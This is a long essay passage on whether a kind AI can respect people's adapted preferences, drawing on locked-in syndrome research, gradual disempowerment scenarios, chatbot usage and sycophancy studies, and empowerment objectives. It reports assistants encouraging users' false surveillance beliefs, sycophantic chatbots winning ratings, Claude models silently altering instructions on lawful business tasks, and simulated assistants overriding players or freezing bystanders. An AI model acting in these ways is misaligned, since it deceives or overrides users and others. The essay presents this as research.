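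*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed members of the same association over six years. Of the 197 people sent questionnaires in 2007, 67 replied, and 39 of those replied again in 2013. Only 30 rated their lives both times, and 21 of them gave the same or a higher rating the second time. The two French surveys began within about a year of each other and probably share many participants, so they shouldn't count as independent findings.

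Outsiders have clearly misjudged some of these lives. Even on the most pessimistic assumption, more than a quarter of the people Bruno and colleagues invited rated their lives at or above the midpoint between their worst and best periods. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) also reports that previous studies found patients' quality of life to be better than carers and relatives assumed. These findings don't show whether outsiders wrongly imagined the patients' daily lives or failed to foresee how much the patients would change.

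Rousseau and colleagues describe three ways patients' answers can change although their condition doesn't. Patients may redefine a good life, give more importance to things they can still do, or use the scale differently, so that a +3 means less than it once did. Only the last clearly makes the rating misleading. Someone who used to care most about sport and now cares most about her family has new preferences, and a helper has no obvious reason to prefer the old ones. Asking patients to compare their lives with their own best period makes it harder for them to lower their standards for each score, but their memories can shift too. A single number also can't show which change took place.

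*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS, suggests that their quality-of-life ratings may also measure something different from what outsiders assume. It found that people asked about their quality of life reported the good things they still experienced, without weighing these against their losses.

Happiness also rose with time since the injury in the survey by Bruno and colleagues. Patients may have adapted, or the unhappiest may have died sooner. Deaths are a less likely explanation in the later study, which recorded only two over the six years, although 28 of the 67 people didn't reply again. Not everyone adapts. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites research in which some people's well-being declined for a long time after they became disabled.

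A high rating also doesn't mean someone wants nothing more. In the survey by Bruno and colleagues, only 21% of patients spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and only half of the happy ones wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 respondents were in pain. Most of those hadn't told staff, yet 14 were willing to try further treatments such as hypnosis. A helper that took their silence as contentment would have missed this, but could have learned it by asking, without any theory of their ideal preferences.

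These studies support Barnes's warning that how bad a life looks from outside is poor evidence that the person is wrong to be content with it, but they don't show that Jayamma's acceptance was sound. Most locked-in patients had lived for decades without paralysis and could compare the two conditions, whereas Jayamma had never worked anywhere that paid women equally. Her employer also chose her wages, while nobody was keeping the patients paralysed.

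### Humans who accept having no say

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and governments without any AI seizing power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces these contributions, companies and governments have less reason to serve people. In the milder version, people stay rich, crime falls and the arts thrive, but AI systems make most of the important decisions. In the harsher version, people can't afford food or land, and a kind helper can see what is wrong without a theory of adaptive preferences. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios, but the milder version raises a question about acceptance regardless of how likely it is.

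A slightly kind AI might bring about something similar. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs with a little concern for humanity could keep it alive but permanently powerless, much as humans probably wouldn't let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it with almost no sacrifice. People might also hand over control willingly. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines them becoming "happy slaves" to an AI that relieves them of deciding what to eat, whom to date and how to vote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that some users of current assistants already give favourable ratings to conversations that could weaken their judgment.

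Imagine Nadia, who was born into the milder version. She is healthy, loves her friends and spends her days restoring old boats. When her assistant asks whether she would like humans to have a real say in how society is run, she says it sounds exhausting. The accounts of Elster, Nussbaum, Khader, Dorsey and Begon have quite different implications for what her assistant should do, though none of them was writing about AI.

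| Account | What a kind helper would do | Whose standard it uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elster | Find out whether she stopped wanting a say because it was hopeless, then offer a real one and ask again | Mostly Nadia's |
| Nussbaum | Give her a real say whether or not she asks, and let her ignore it | The list's for the opportunity, Nadia's for using it |
| Khader | Discuss with her what having no say costs her, and let her experience having one | Partly the helper's, at least to begin with |
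| Dorsey | Ignore whether she adapted, and explain what else is wrong with her preference, if anything | Depends on the explanation |
| Begon | Ask whether she is owed a say even if she doesn't want one | A theory of justice |

Barnes's argument doesn't transfer easily to Nadia's case. Barnes defends disability as a way of being different, which doesn't commit her to defending how societies treat disabled people, and Nadia's lack of a say is more like bad treatment than a disability. Still, Barnes's warning about circular reasoning applies. The helper can't assume that a life without political power is worse and then dismiss Nadia's contentment on that basis.

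Elster's account provides a useful test. If someone is free to do otherwise and still wants what she has, her contentment can't be due to a lack of options. Locked-in patients can't take this test, because nobody can cure them and ask again. Nadia could, since the AI systems that run her society could hand some decisions back. For the same reason, her acceptance gives them a weak excuse for keeping power. A child is right to stop wishing for wings, because nobody is withholding them, but the AI systems are the reason Nadia has no say.

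Offering her a real choice may be difficult, however. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal right to overrule a superintelligent AI isn't enough if people can't use it in practice. Nadia might reasonably decline a veto over laws she had no hope of understanding. The helper would learn little from her refusal about whether she wanted a say that she could use. To find that out, the systems might have to leave some matters entirely to humans and accept slower or worse decisions about them.

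Khader's account is weak here because it counts a preference as adaptive only if the person might be persuaded to change it, and a very persuasive AI could probably talk Nadia into wanting a say, or out of it. Her agreement afterwards would show very little. What she wanted after living for a year in a town that runs its own affairs would be better evidence, particularly if the AI systems stayed out of her discussions about it.

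Her answers may also depend on who is asking. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses the republican idea of freedom, which holds that a slave is unfree even if a kindly master never interferes, because the master could do so at any moment. Such a slave will probably learn to do what the master wants without being told. Nadia may have learned that wanting power makes life awkward, much as locked-in patients may hesitate to complain when their carer is writing down their answers. If the AI systems want to keep control, they benefit from her acceptance, which is a reason for someone else to assess it.

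### Whether correcting her would be deferential

A helper practises deferential care when it offers Nadia a workable say, tells her truthfully what it would involve and accepts her answer. It also does so when it points out that having no say already frustrates something she wants, such as keeping the harbour where she works on her boats. A helper that sets out to make her discontented because it believes free citizens live better lives practises benefactor-defined care, though it might still be right. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and public health programmes already shape people's preferences deliberately, and that few people object when the preference being changed is for an addictive drug.

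*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) similarly distinguishes assistance from domination. Someone who assists another person supports her ability to choose because the choice matters to her own idea of a good life, while someone who dominates her steers her choices towards other goals. On this view, the AI would be mildly dominating Nadia if it talked her into politics to serve its own ideals, or if it soothed her out of an interest in politics to preserve order.

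Serving only Nadia's stated wants is also risky. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that AI systems that aim at people's intentions will erode people's control over the world, partly because research on accurately representing human values neglects how those values change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI could pursue a person's stated objective while gradually making her less able to revise it. On that paper's view, it matters not only whether Nadia gets what she seems to want, but also whether she has meaningful options, understands the consequences, can refuse or leave, can change her aims, and can take part in governing the systems that shape her choices.

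Someone chose these conditions too, and the last one assumes much of what Nadia disputes. The others are easier to defend on deferential grounds, because without them her answer is little evidence of what she wants. If she meets them and still prefers her boats, a deferential helper has no further reason to try to change her mind. A helper that follows Nussbaum would keep the opportunity open anyway, which would place almost no burden on Nadia.

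Kulveit and colleagues recognize that culture shapes what people want, but think we can still analyse how different cultures affect people's welfare. They don't say by whose standard. They also warn that people might not recognize some of the harms, and that the loss of influence could be permanent. If it is, Nadia's choice also settles the matter for people who aren't born yet. She can give up her own say, but a helper that defers to her can't ask her future grandchildren whether they would do the same, so it should also keep open their option of having a say.

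## Trials and usage records of AI assistants

People already ask AI assistants whether to leave a partner, what to text an ex and who was right in a quarrel. Many rate the answers with a thumbs up or down. Companies have trained assistants on people's ratings, so it matters whether people still approve later of help they liked at the time. Researchers have studied this by using software to sort large numbers of real conversations, and by giving people different assistants for several weeks.

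### Measuring a loss of one's own judgment

The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?*, led by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma's team wanted to measure *situational disempowerment*, which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit her values.

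For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might falsely convince him that the forest is only degraded scrub. It might get the facts right but pressure him to put jobs first, although he cares more about nature. Or it might draft a public comment for him that doesn't express his view.

This standard defers to the person, because her own values determine whether the help went wrong. The team counts only lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, so a craving wouldn't qualify. They think each person has to discover these values for herself, and an assistant that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering her, even if it means well. But the definition gives no way to tell which values are authentic. Frankfurt and Watson struggled with this even for imaginary people whose minds they could describe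 in full, and a chat transcript shows much less of a person's mind.

The team therefore mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, "none" meant that the assistant helped the user clarify her own values, and "severe" meant that she systematically handed her moral judgment over to the assistant.

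Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

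These figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test when there are only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. The ratings also treat a direct moral verdict as riskier than a range of perspectives, and some users may want a verdict for the same reason they would go to a priest or a blunt friend. Sharma's team accepts that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself.

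### What regret can detect

To find out how people felt about such conversations, the team sampled more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This pattern held for beliefs, value judgments and actions, and was similar across subjects. Users may have enjoyed being flattered, or the conversations may have helped them. We can't tell which from the data, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

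The team also looked for signs within a conversation that a distortion had actually happened. The table shows how often they found such signs in the 1.5 million conversations and how users rated similar conversations in the separate sample.

| What the assistant distorted | Typical sign that it had happened | Share of the 1.5 million | Ratings in the other sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | The user acts on a false belief | 0.048% | Above average |
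| Value judgments | The user regrets or resents having accepted the assistant's judgment | None found | Well below average |
| Actions | The user regrets what the assistant led them to do | 0.018% | Well below average |

Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Others had come to believe, with Claude's encouragement, that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Most of these users kept believing it, and some thanked Claude. People can regret a false belief only after they stop holding it, so their regret can't be used to detect this kind of harm while it is happening.

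The low ratings in the last two rows are less informative than they look. The classifier often identified distorted values and actions by the user's regret, and people who have just expressed regret will naturally give a poor rating. Regret also doesn't always mean that a message was inauthentic. A man might mean every word of a message and regret sending it only because the woman then blocks him.

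Distorted values are probably the hardest to detect. If an assistant persuades a woman that the police are following her, someone else can check whether they are, but if it gradually persuades her that loyalty to friends is for fools, there is no similar fact to check, and she may never regret the change. The team found no cases of this in the larger sample, but they note that people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before noticing. Relying on regret therefore has the same weakness as relying on later consent.

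High ratings for disempowering answers would do more harm if training directly reinforced those answers. Sharma's team checked for this risk in one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which score possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring one. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers chosen at random. So this preference model didn't favour such answers, as users apparently did, but it didn't select against them either.

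### A month with a warmer assistant

Unlike usage records, randomized trials can show what would have happened with a different assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made five versions of it, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences of their own, and expressed interest in the relationship. The researchers randomly chose which version each person got, whether that person discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

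After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones and includes some questions that the researchers asked weekly or at the end.

| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points |
| How helpful, over the whole month | No reliable difference |
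| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points |

The warm versions' advantage in engagement shrank as people slowly tired of them and grew to like the cold ones. A company that compared the versions using first-day ratings would overestimate the appeal of warmth nearly threefold, but it would still choose a warm version based on ratings from the twentieth day.

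The researchers were more worried about people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They classed 23% of participants as showing this pattern over the month. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed it. Neither warmth nor memory had any detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

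This pattern resembles that of the smoker, who craves cigarettes more than she enjoys them, but the evidence for dependence is fairly weak. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and most of the rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. People also grow more attached to their friends as the novelty wears off. The researchers answer that people feel increasingly understood as a friendship deepens, whereas participants felt less understood over time, especially with the warmer versions, where the decline was faster.

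At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. In a parallel trial, in which 1,506 other people talked to it only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high. The researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The trial repeatedly measured what people currently felt and wanted. It didn't measure whether they were glad to have spent a month this way or would recommend it to others. The results therefore show that people's present wants changed with experience, but not how they judged that experience on reflection.

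### Choosing to be agreed with

Another trial tested agreement instead of warmth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three chatbots or to none. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed whatever the user thought, the neutral one presented several perspectives, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. Over three weeks, people had 12 conversations with their chatbot about personal decisions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

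People who used the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to follow its advice. But they became slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral chatbot. They spent just as much time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this seems to explain much of their lower satisfaction.

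In this trial, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, whereas in the British trial this feeling declined. The difference may be due to the different models and the different ways participants were asked the question. People may also tire less quickly of agreement than of displays of affection, which would make it harder to detect flattery by waiting for them to tire of it.

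In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a style won't be enough to prevent sycophancy.

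That may be right, but these 500 people had exchanged only a few messages with each chatbot. Nobody told them that three weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them might make their friends seem a little less satisfying, and the people in the three-week trial didn't get to choose. An experiment could offer both groups the choice and explain the finding to half of each. If most people still chose the sycophantic chatbot, a deferential helper would have a good reason to provide it.

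*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to recording people's considered judgments of their own AI use. The researchers collected about 140,000 prompts from the chat histories of 52 people and looked for occasions when participants had treated an AI as an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether a relationship was right for them. Many who saw the analysis of their own histories hadn't realized how often they did this, and they were dissatisfied with it.

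These people were reacting to their own records, with information they had previously lacked, so their answers are better evidence of reflective preferences than a thumbs up. However, 52 people who are willing to hand over their chat histories may not be typical, and telling someone how often she consults an "oracle" may make her feel that she ought to be embarrassed. Presenting the same records to other participants as examples of getting useful advice would help to test whether the wording affected the answers. It would also help to know whether the dissatisfied participants later changed their behavior, since people often disapprove of habits they choose to keep.

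### What the developers have written down

The leading developers have stated in writing that immediate approval isn't enough. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on almost exactly this choice between readings. According to the passage, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own.

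OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If someone wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it. It should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". The model may invite reflection, but it may not act on idealized preferences that the user hasn't confirmed. If the user still wants to send the email after thinking about it, the model should respect that decision, within OpenAI's other rules.

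Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't explain what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, because asking once takes almost no effort. A harder case is a man who has the model write every message to his girlfriend, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. *Who's in Charge?* describes conversations like this, with 50 to 100 exchanges or more. The model could ask him once whether he would rather find his own words. If he says no, the passage gives little guidance on whether to ask again the next week.

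Anthropic's constitution leaves Claude more room to judge because it combines immediate desires, long-term wellbeing and endorsement on reflection. Claude would have to estimate whether the man with the girlfriend would endorse depending on it this much. The reactions of the 52 people who saw their own records suggest that some users wouldn't. But such results don't show whether he is one of them, so Claude would still have to ask him.

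Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec do not reliably describe what the models do. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's similar warning that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

A test from December 2026 suggests that the difference can be large. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms or a personnel policy, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. When challenged on 65 of these changes, Claude admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgment.

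The admissions are weak evidence of why Claude made the changes, because a model may agree with an accusation even when it is false. A personnel policy also affects employees, so some of the changes may have protected people other than the user. But Claude could have protected them openly, by refusing or by marking what it had changed. A silent change is hard to defend even as care for the user's idealized preferences, because she has no chance to correct the model if it has misjudged what she wants.

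### What a superintelligence would change

In all these studies, people could often see through the assistants. The users who said "it wasn't me" could tell that the words didn't sound like them, and in many cases the other person had reacted badly. A superintelligent assistant could presumably write a message that the man recognized as his own and that his girlfriend loved. The records would then show no regret, whether the assistant had expressed his values well or had slowly changed them to match its messages. So if regret became rarer as assistants improved, they could be serving people better or getting better at winning them over.

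The trials avoid some of this problem because they don't depend on anyone noticing a change. Researchers found the small fall in social satisfaction by comparing people who had used different chatbots. But this method needs a comparison group that the assistant hasn't influenced. A superintelligence would leave no such group if it advised nearly everyone and shaped the news and culture that reached the rest. The trials also lasted no more than four weeks, whereas the man who came to watch one film a day changed over thirty years.

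Current assistants are also weak evidence about the motives that Soares and Christiano were arguing about. They may flatter people largely because developers trained them on human approval. A superintelligence that cared slightly about humans might have no interest in their approval, so it might not flatter them, but it might also pay less attention to their complaints. The chatbot studies are more useful for judging the plan of building a kind AI by rewarding it for whatever people say they like. Even the fairly weak models in these trials won higher ratings in the first few conversations than people's later experience supported, and a much more capable system trained in the same way would probably be better at earning such inflated ratings.

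## Empowering people instead of modelling their ideal preferences

Every standard so far requires a helper to judge something about the smoker that it can easily get wrong, such as which of her wants count or whether she will be glad later. To avoid this, some researchers propose that a kind AI should give people the means, information and time to make up their own minds, and then let them choose. The smoker's assistant would make sure she could buy cigarettes, get treatment and learn her risks, and would leave the decision to her.

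### A long reflection

For humanity as a whole, the best-known version of this idea is the *long reflection*, a period in which people would put off irreversible decisions until they had worked out what is worth doing. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both argued for it. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from Ord's book *The Precipice*, in which humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe and can then "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". *Long reflection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites estimates of how long this would take, from centuries (Ord) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill).

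Unlike extrapolated volition, a long reflection has real people do the thinking, so they can object along the way. An AI's only role would be to keep their options open, which is hard because ordinary life is full of irreversible changes. Couples have children, languages die out and cities build over marshes. An AI couldn't prevent all of these without preventing ordinary life, so it would need a view about which ones are important enough to prevent.

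Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could sustain a long reflection for 10,000 years without harming themselves or their environment, and suggests that moral philosophy may have to take place within ordinary life. Ending the reflection is also a problem, because requiring near-unanimous agreement would let a small minority prolong it forever, while requiring less would let some people commit humanity to a future before others have finished thinking.

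### Counting what a person can bring about

The technical version of the proposal measures people's options with a number. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined *empowerment* as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and later states of the world. Engineers use channel capacity to measure how much information a noisy line can carry. Here, the person's actions are the message and the resulting state is what arrives at the other end. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give a formula that we can simplify to:

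E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

s is the current state, A is what the person does, S′ is the state that follows, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The first H is how uncertain the outcome is before we know what she does. The second is how uncertain it remains once we know, which is the part due to chance. The maximum is over all the ways she could mix her possible actions.

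Suppose a woman faces four doors, each of which reliably leads to a different room. If she picks one at random, the outcome has log2(4) = 2 bits of uncertainty, and none remains once we know which door she took, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If an AI instead carries her to the best room whatever she does, only one outcome is possible, and her empowerment is log2(1) = 0, however good the room is. Unreliable doors also reduce her empowerment. With two doors, each of which leads to the other's room one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

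Du and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this with a robot that controls four doors. If the robot tries to guess where a person is going, it may open B when she wants C, but if it maximizes her empowerment, it opens both. Opening A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C, would not increase her empowerment. The designers decided to count only destinations, but she might also care which way she goes, perhaps because D's route passes a friend's office.

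### Testing empowering assistants

Du and colleagues first simulated a person in the middle of a grid, with blocks on all four sides that only the assistant could move. When the assistant had to guess the person's goal from two candidates that included the right one, the person always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When neither candidate was right, the person reached the goal 55% of the time, because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of it. With an assistant that maximized empowerment, the person always succeeded but took 4.8 steps. Guessing therefore worked better, as long as the assistant had a short and correct list of goals.

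They then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. An assistant that couldn't see the flags shared the controls. Its training rewarded successful landings, and one version also received a bonus for empowerment, which the researchers estimated roughly from how much the lander's final position varied across ten random continuations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this version and 17% without the bonus. The bonus led the assistant to steady the craft, which made steering easier. But when the researchers made the bonus too large, the assistant overrode the players and hovered, presumably because a landed craft can no longer move anywhere else. This failure is worrying because people usually want options so that they can eventually take one.

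Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the method work in more complex settings. They used *effective empowerment*, which measures how much influence a person's actual actions have, rather than the most influence they could have. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant and a simulated player scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 5 for the earlier method. They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment puts a lower bound on how well people achieve their own goals on average. But the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, including states that few people would want.

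Effective empowerment also gives decisive people strangely low scores. If someone always does the same thing in a given situation, her action carries no information, so her score there is zero even if she has many alternatives and loves her choice.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. If the next piece of code is easy to predict, a programmer gains little influence by writing it, so the assistant should write it and stop before the next real decision. The training requires no ratings from people. The researchers cut existing programs off at random points, used a language model to estimate how predictable the rest was, and trained the assistant to suggest the longest continuation that was predictable enough.

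Eighteen people used this assistant and an untrained one, which could suggest at most 20 tokens (word fragments) at a time. They spent 15 minutes with each and didn't know which was which.

| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen as more enjoyable to use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
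| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People clearly preferred the trained assistant, but it also interrupted them less and made shorter suggestions, which could explain much of the preference. Simulations suggest that ending suggestions at the right point helped too. With a language model playing the programmer on 554 problems, the method beat assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The simulated programmer's success rate was, on average, nearly three times its rate with one of those assistants.

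Ellis and colleagues suggest extending this to assistants that act for a person whenever the person's next action is predictable. Such an assistant would automatically buy the carton for the smoker who buys one every Friday. That would serve her habit and remove the moment when she might have hesitated.

### A measure of long-term human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure of many people's power to reach their goals. The AI considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates how likely she would be to reach each one if she tried, rather than guessing her actual goals. In a small simulation, a locked door stood between a person and part of a grid. In all five training runs, a robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person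 wanted to go.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) revised the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* and derived most of it from explicit axioms. The revised measure has four layers, shown here in slightly simplified notation.

| Layer | Formula | Why it has this form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to reach one goal, C | 1 if she has reached it; otherwise γ times the expected C one step later, or 0 if no step follows | Goals can stop mattering, so delay counts against them |
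| One person's power, I | log2 of the sum of C^ζ over all her possible goals, with ζ above 1 | Reliable options count for more than gambles, and power in unconnected parts of life adds up |
| Everyone's power at one time, P | −log2 of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people | Gains count for more when they go to people with little power |
| Long-term power, L | −log2 of the expected value of (the sum of δ^t × 2^(−ηP) over future times t)^ρ | Very low power at any time counts heavily, and so does the risk of it |

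γ and δ are both between 0 and 1, and make later results count for less. η and ρ set how strongly the AI avoids uneven power over time and uncertainty about it. The AI usually picks actions that raise L, but doesn't maximize it completely. Heitzig and Potham expect the measure to miss some aspects of power, and an AI that pushed it to the limit might sacrifice those.

They favour ζ = 2. Someone who can have either of two things for certain then has log2(1² + 1²) = 1 bit, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log2(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

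The third layer partly protects a person's last choice. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, the value used in the 2025 paper. P is then −log2(½ + ½) = 0. If the AI takes away one person's only choice, P falls below 0 however much power the other gains. But with three people at 1 bit each, P starts at about −0.58, and the AI could raise it almost to 0 by taking away one person's choice and making the other two extremely powerful. If eight billion others started with 1 bit each, ξ would have to be about 33 to prevent this. Most real people have far more than 1 bit, so further gains to them would count for much less. Even so, whoever sets ξ decides how many people's gains can justify one person's loss.

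### Helping one person at another's expense

Most assistants work for a single user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated how this affects bystanders. A user and a bystander move around a five-by-five grid of walls and boxes, and each gets a new destination after reaching the current one. The assistant tries either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander counts as disempowered if their empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

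| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Neither objective rewarded harming the bystander. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's destination, couldn't pull them back, and ended up standing on the destination. In another, it repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Maximizing empowerment gave the assistant less reason to do this, probably because it already assumed in its estimates that the bystander wandered at random.

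Some of these cases count as disempowerment only because the assistant is compared with a random one. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident, so the bystander counts as disempowered. The bystander would not count as disempowered if the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing.

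Yang and colleagues also tried maximizing the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer destinations. Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally, and acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. Myers and colleagues warn that someone could reverse the objective and use it to weaken political opponents.

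### People who want fewer options

Myers and colleagues point out that having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but that an assistant shouldn't get in the way of having children. Gamblers who bar themselves from betting sites also want fewer options.

A measure that allows for people's mistakes can handle some of these cases. Suppose the smoker might have either of two goals tonight, to smoke or not to smoke. The table gives invented probabilities that she would achieve each goal if she had it, and her resulting power with ζ = 2.

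| Arrangement | Smokes, if that is her goal | Doesn't smoke, if that is her goal | Her power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cigarettes within reach | 1 | 0.5 | log2(1.25) = 0.32 bits |
| Assistant holds orders for 20 minutes | 0.9 | 0.8 | log2(1.45) = 0.54 bits |
| Assistant refuses all orders | 0 | 1 | log2(1) = 0 bits |

With these numbers, an empowering assistant would choose the 20-minute wait without deciding whether she should smoke. But a complete ban scores lowest, even though it may be what she wants.

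One reply is that banning herself is also an option, so the assistant should offer it. Heitzig and Potham's analysis of commands supports this. Their AI would sometimes ask for confirmation, in case the person had made a mistake or couldn't undo the choice later. In one example, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks once. It would eventually obey, because otherwise the person could never reach that goal.

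Over longer periods, however, the measure counts against smoking, because illness and early death take away options. An AI that gives weight to the smoker's power decades from now has a reason to keep cigarettes from her, even if she has thought about the risk and accepts it. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to provide the means of self-harm only if it thinks the person will very probably not harm herself. The smoker might therefore get the same refusal from this AI as from a benefactor who cares only about her health. The AI would be protecting her future options, which she may value less than it does.

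Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI could give more weight to goals that people probably have. That would help the smoker, but the AI would again have to infer what she wants. Their other suggestion, to use human power as a limit, seems more promising. The AI would help people with what they ask for as long as doing so didn't reduce humanity's long-term power overall. It could then help a family have a child if gains in power elsewhere made up for the holidays they would lose, which is still an odd condition.

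### Power before wisdom

In Soares's story of the wish-granting AI, careless people ruin themselves with powers they aren't ready for. They were extremely empowered just before they made their wishes. A long-term measure of empowerment would do better than a momentary one, because it would also count the options they were about to destroy. An AI that used it might introduce dangerous abilities slowly, or withhold them from people it expected to misuse them. But it would be relying on its own prediction, and someone who disagreed might need the withheld ability to prove it wrong.

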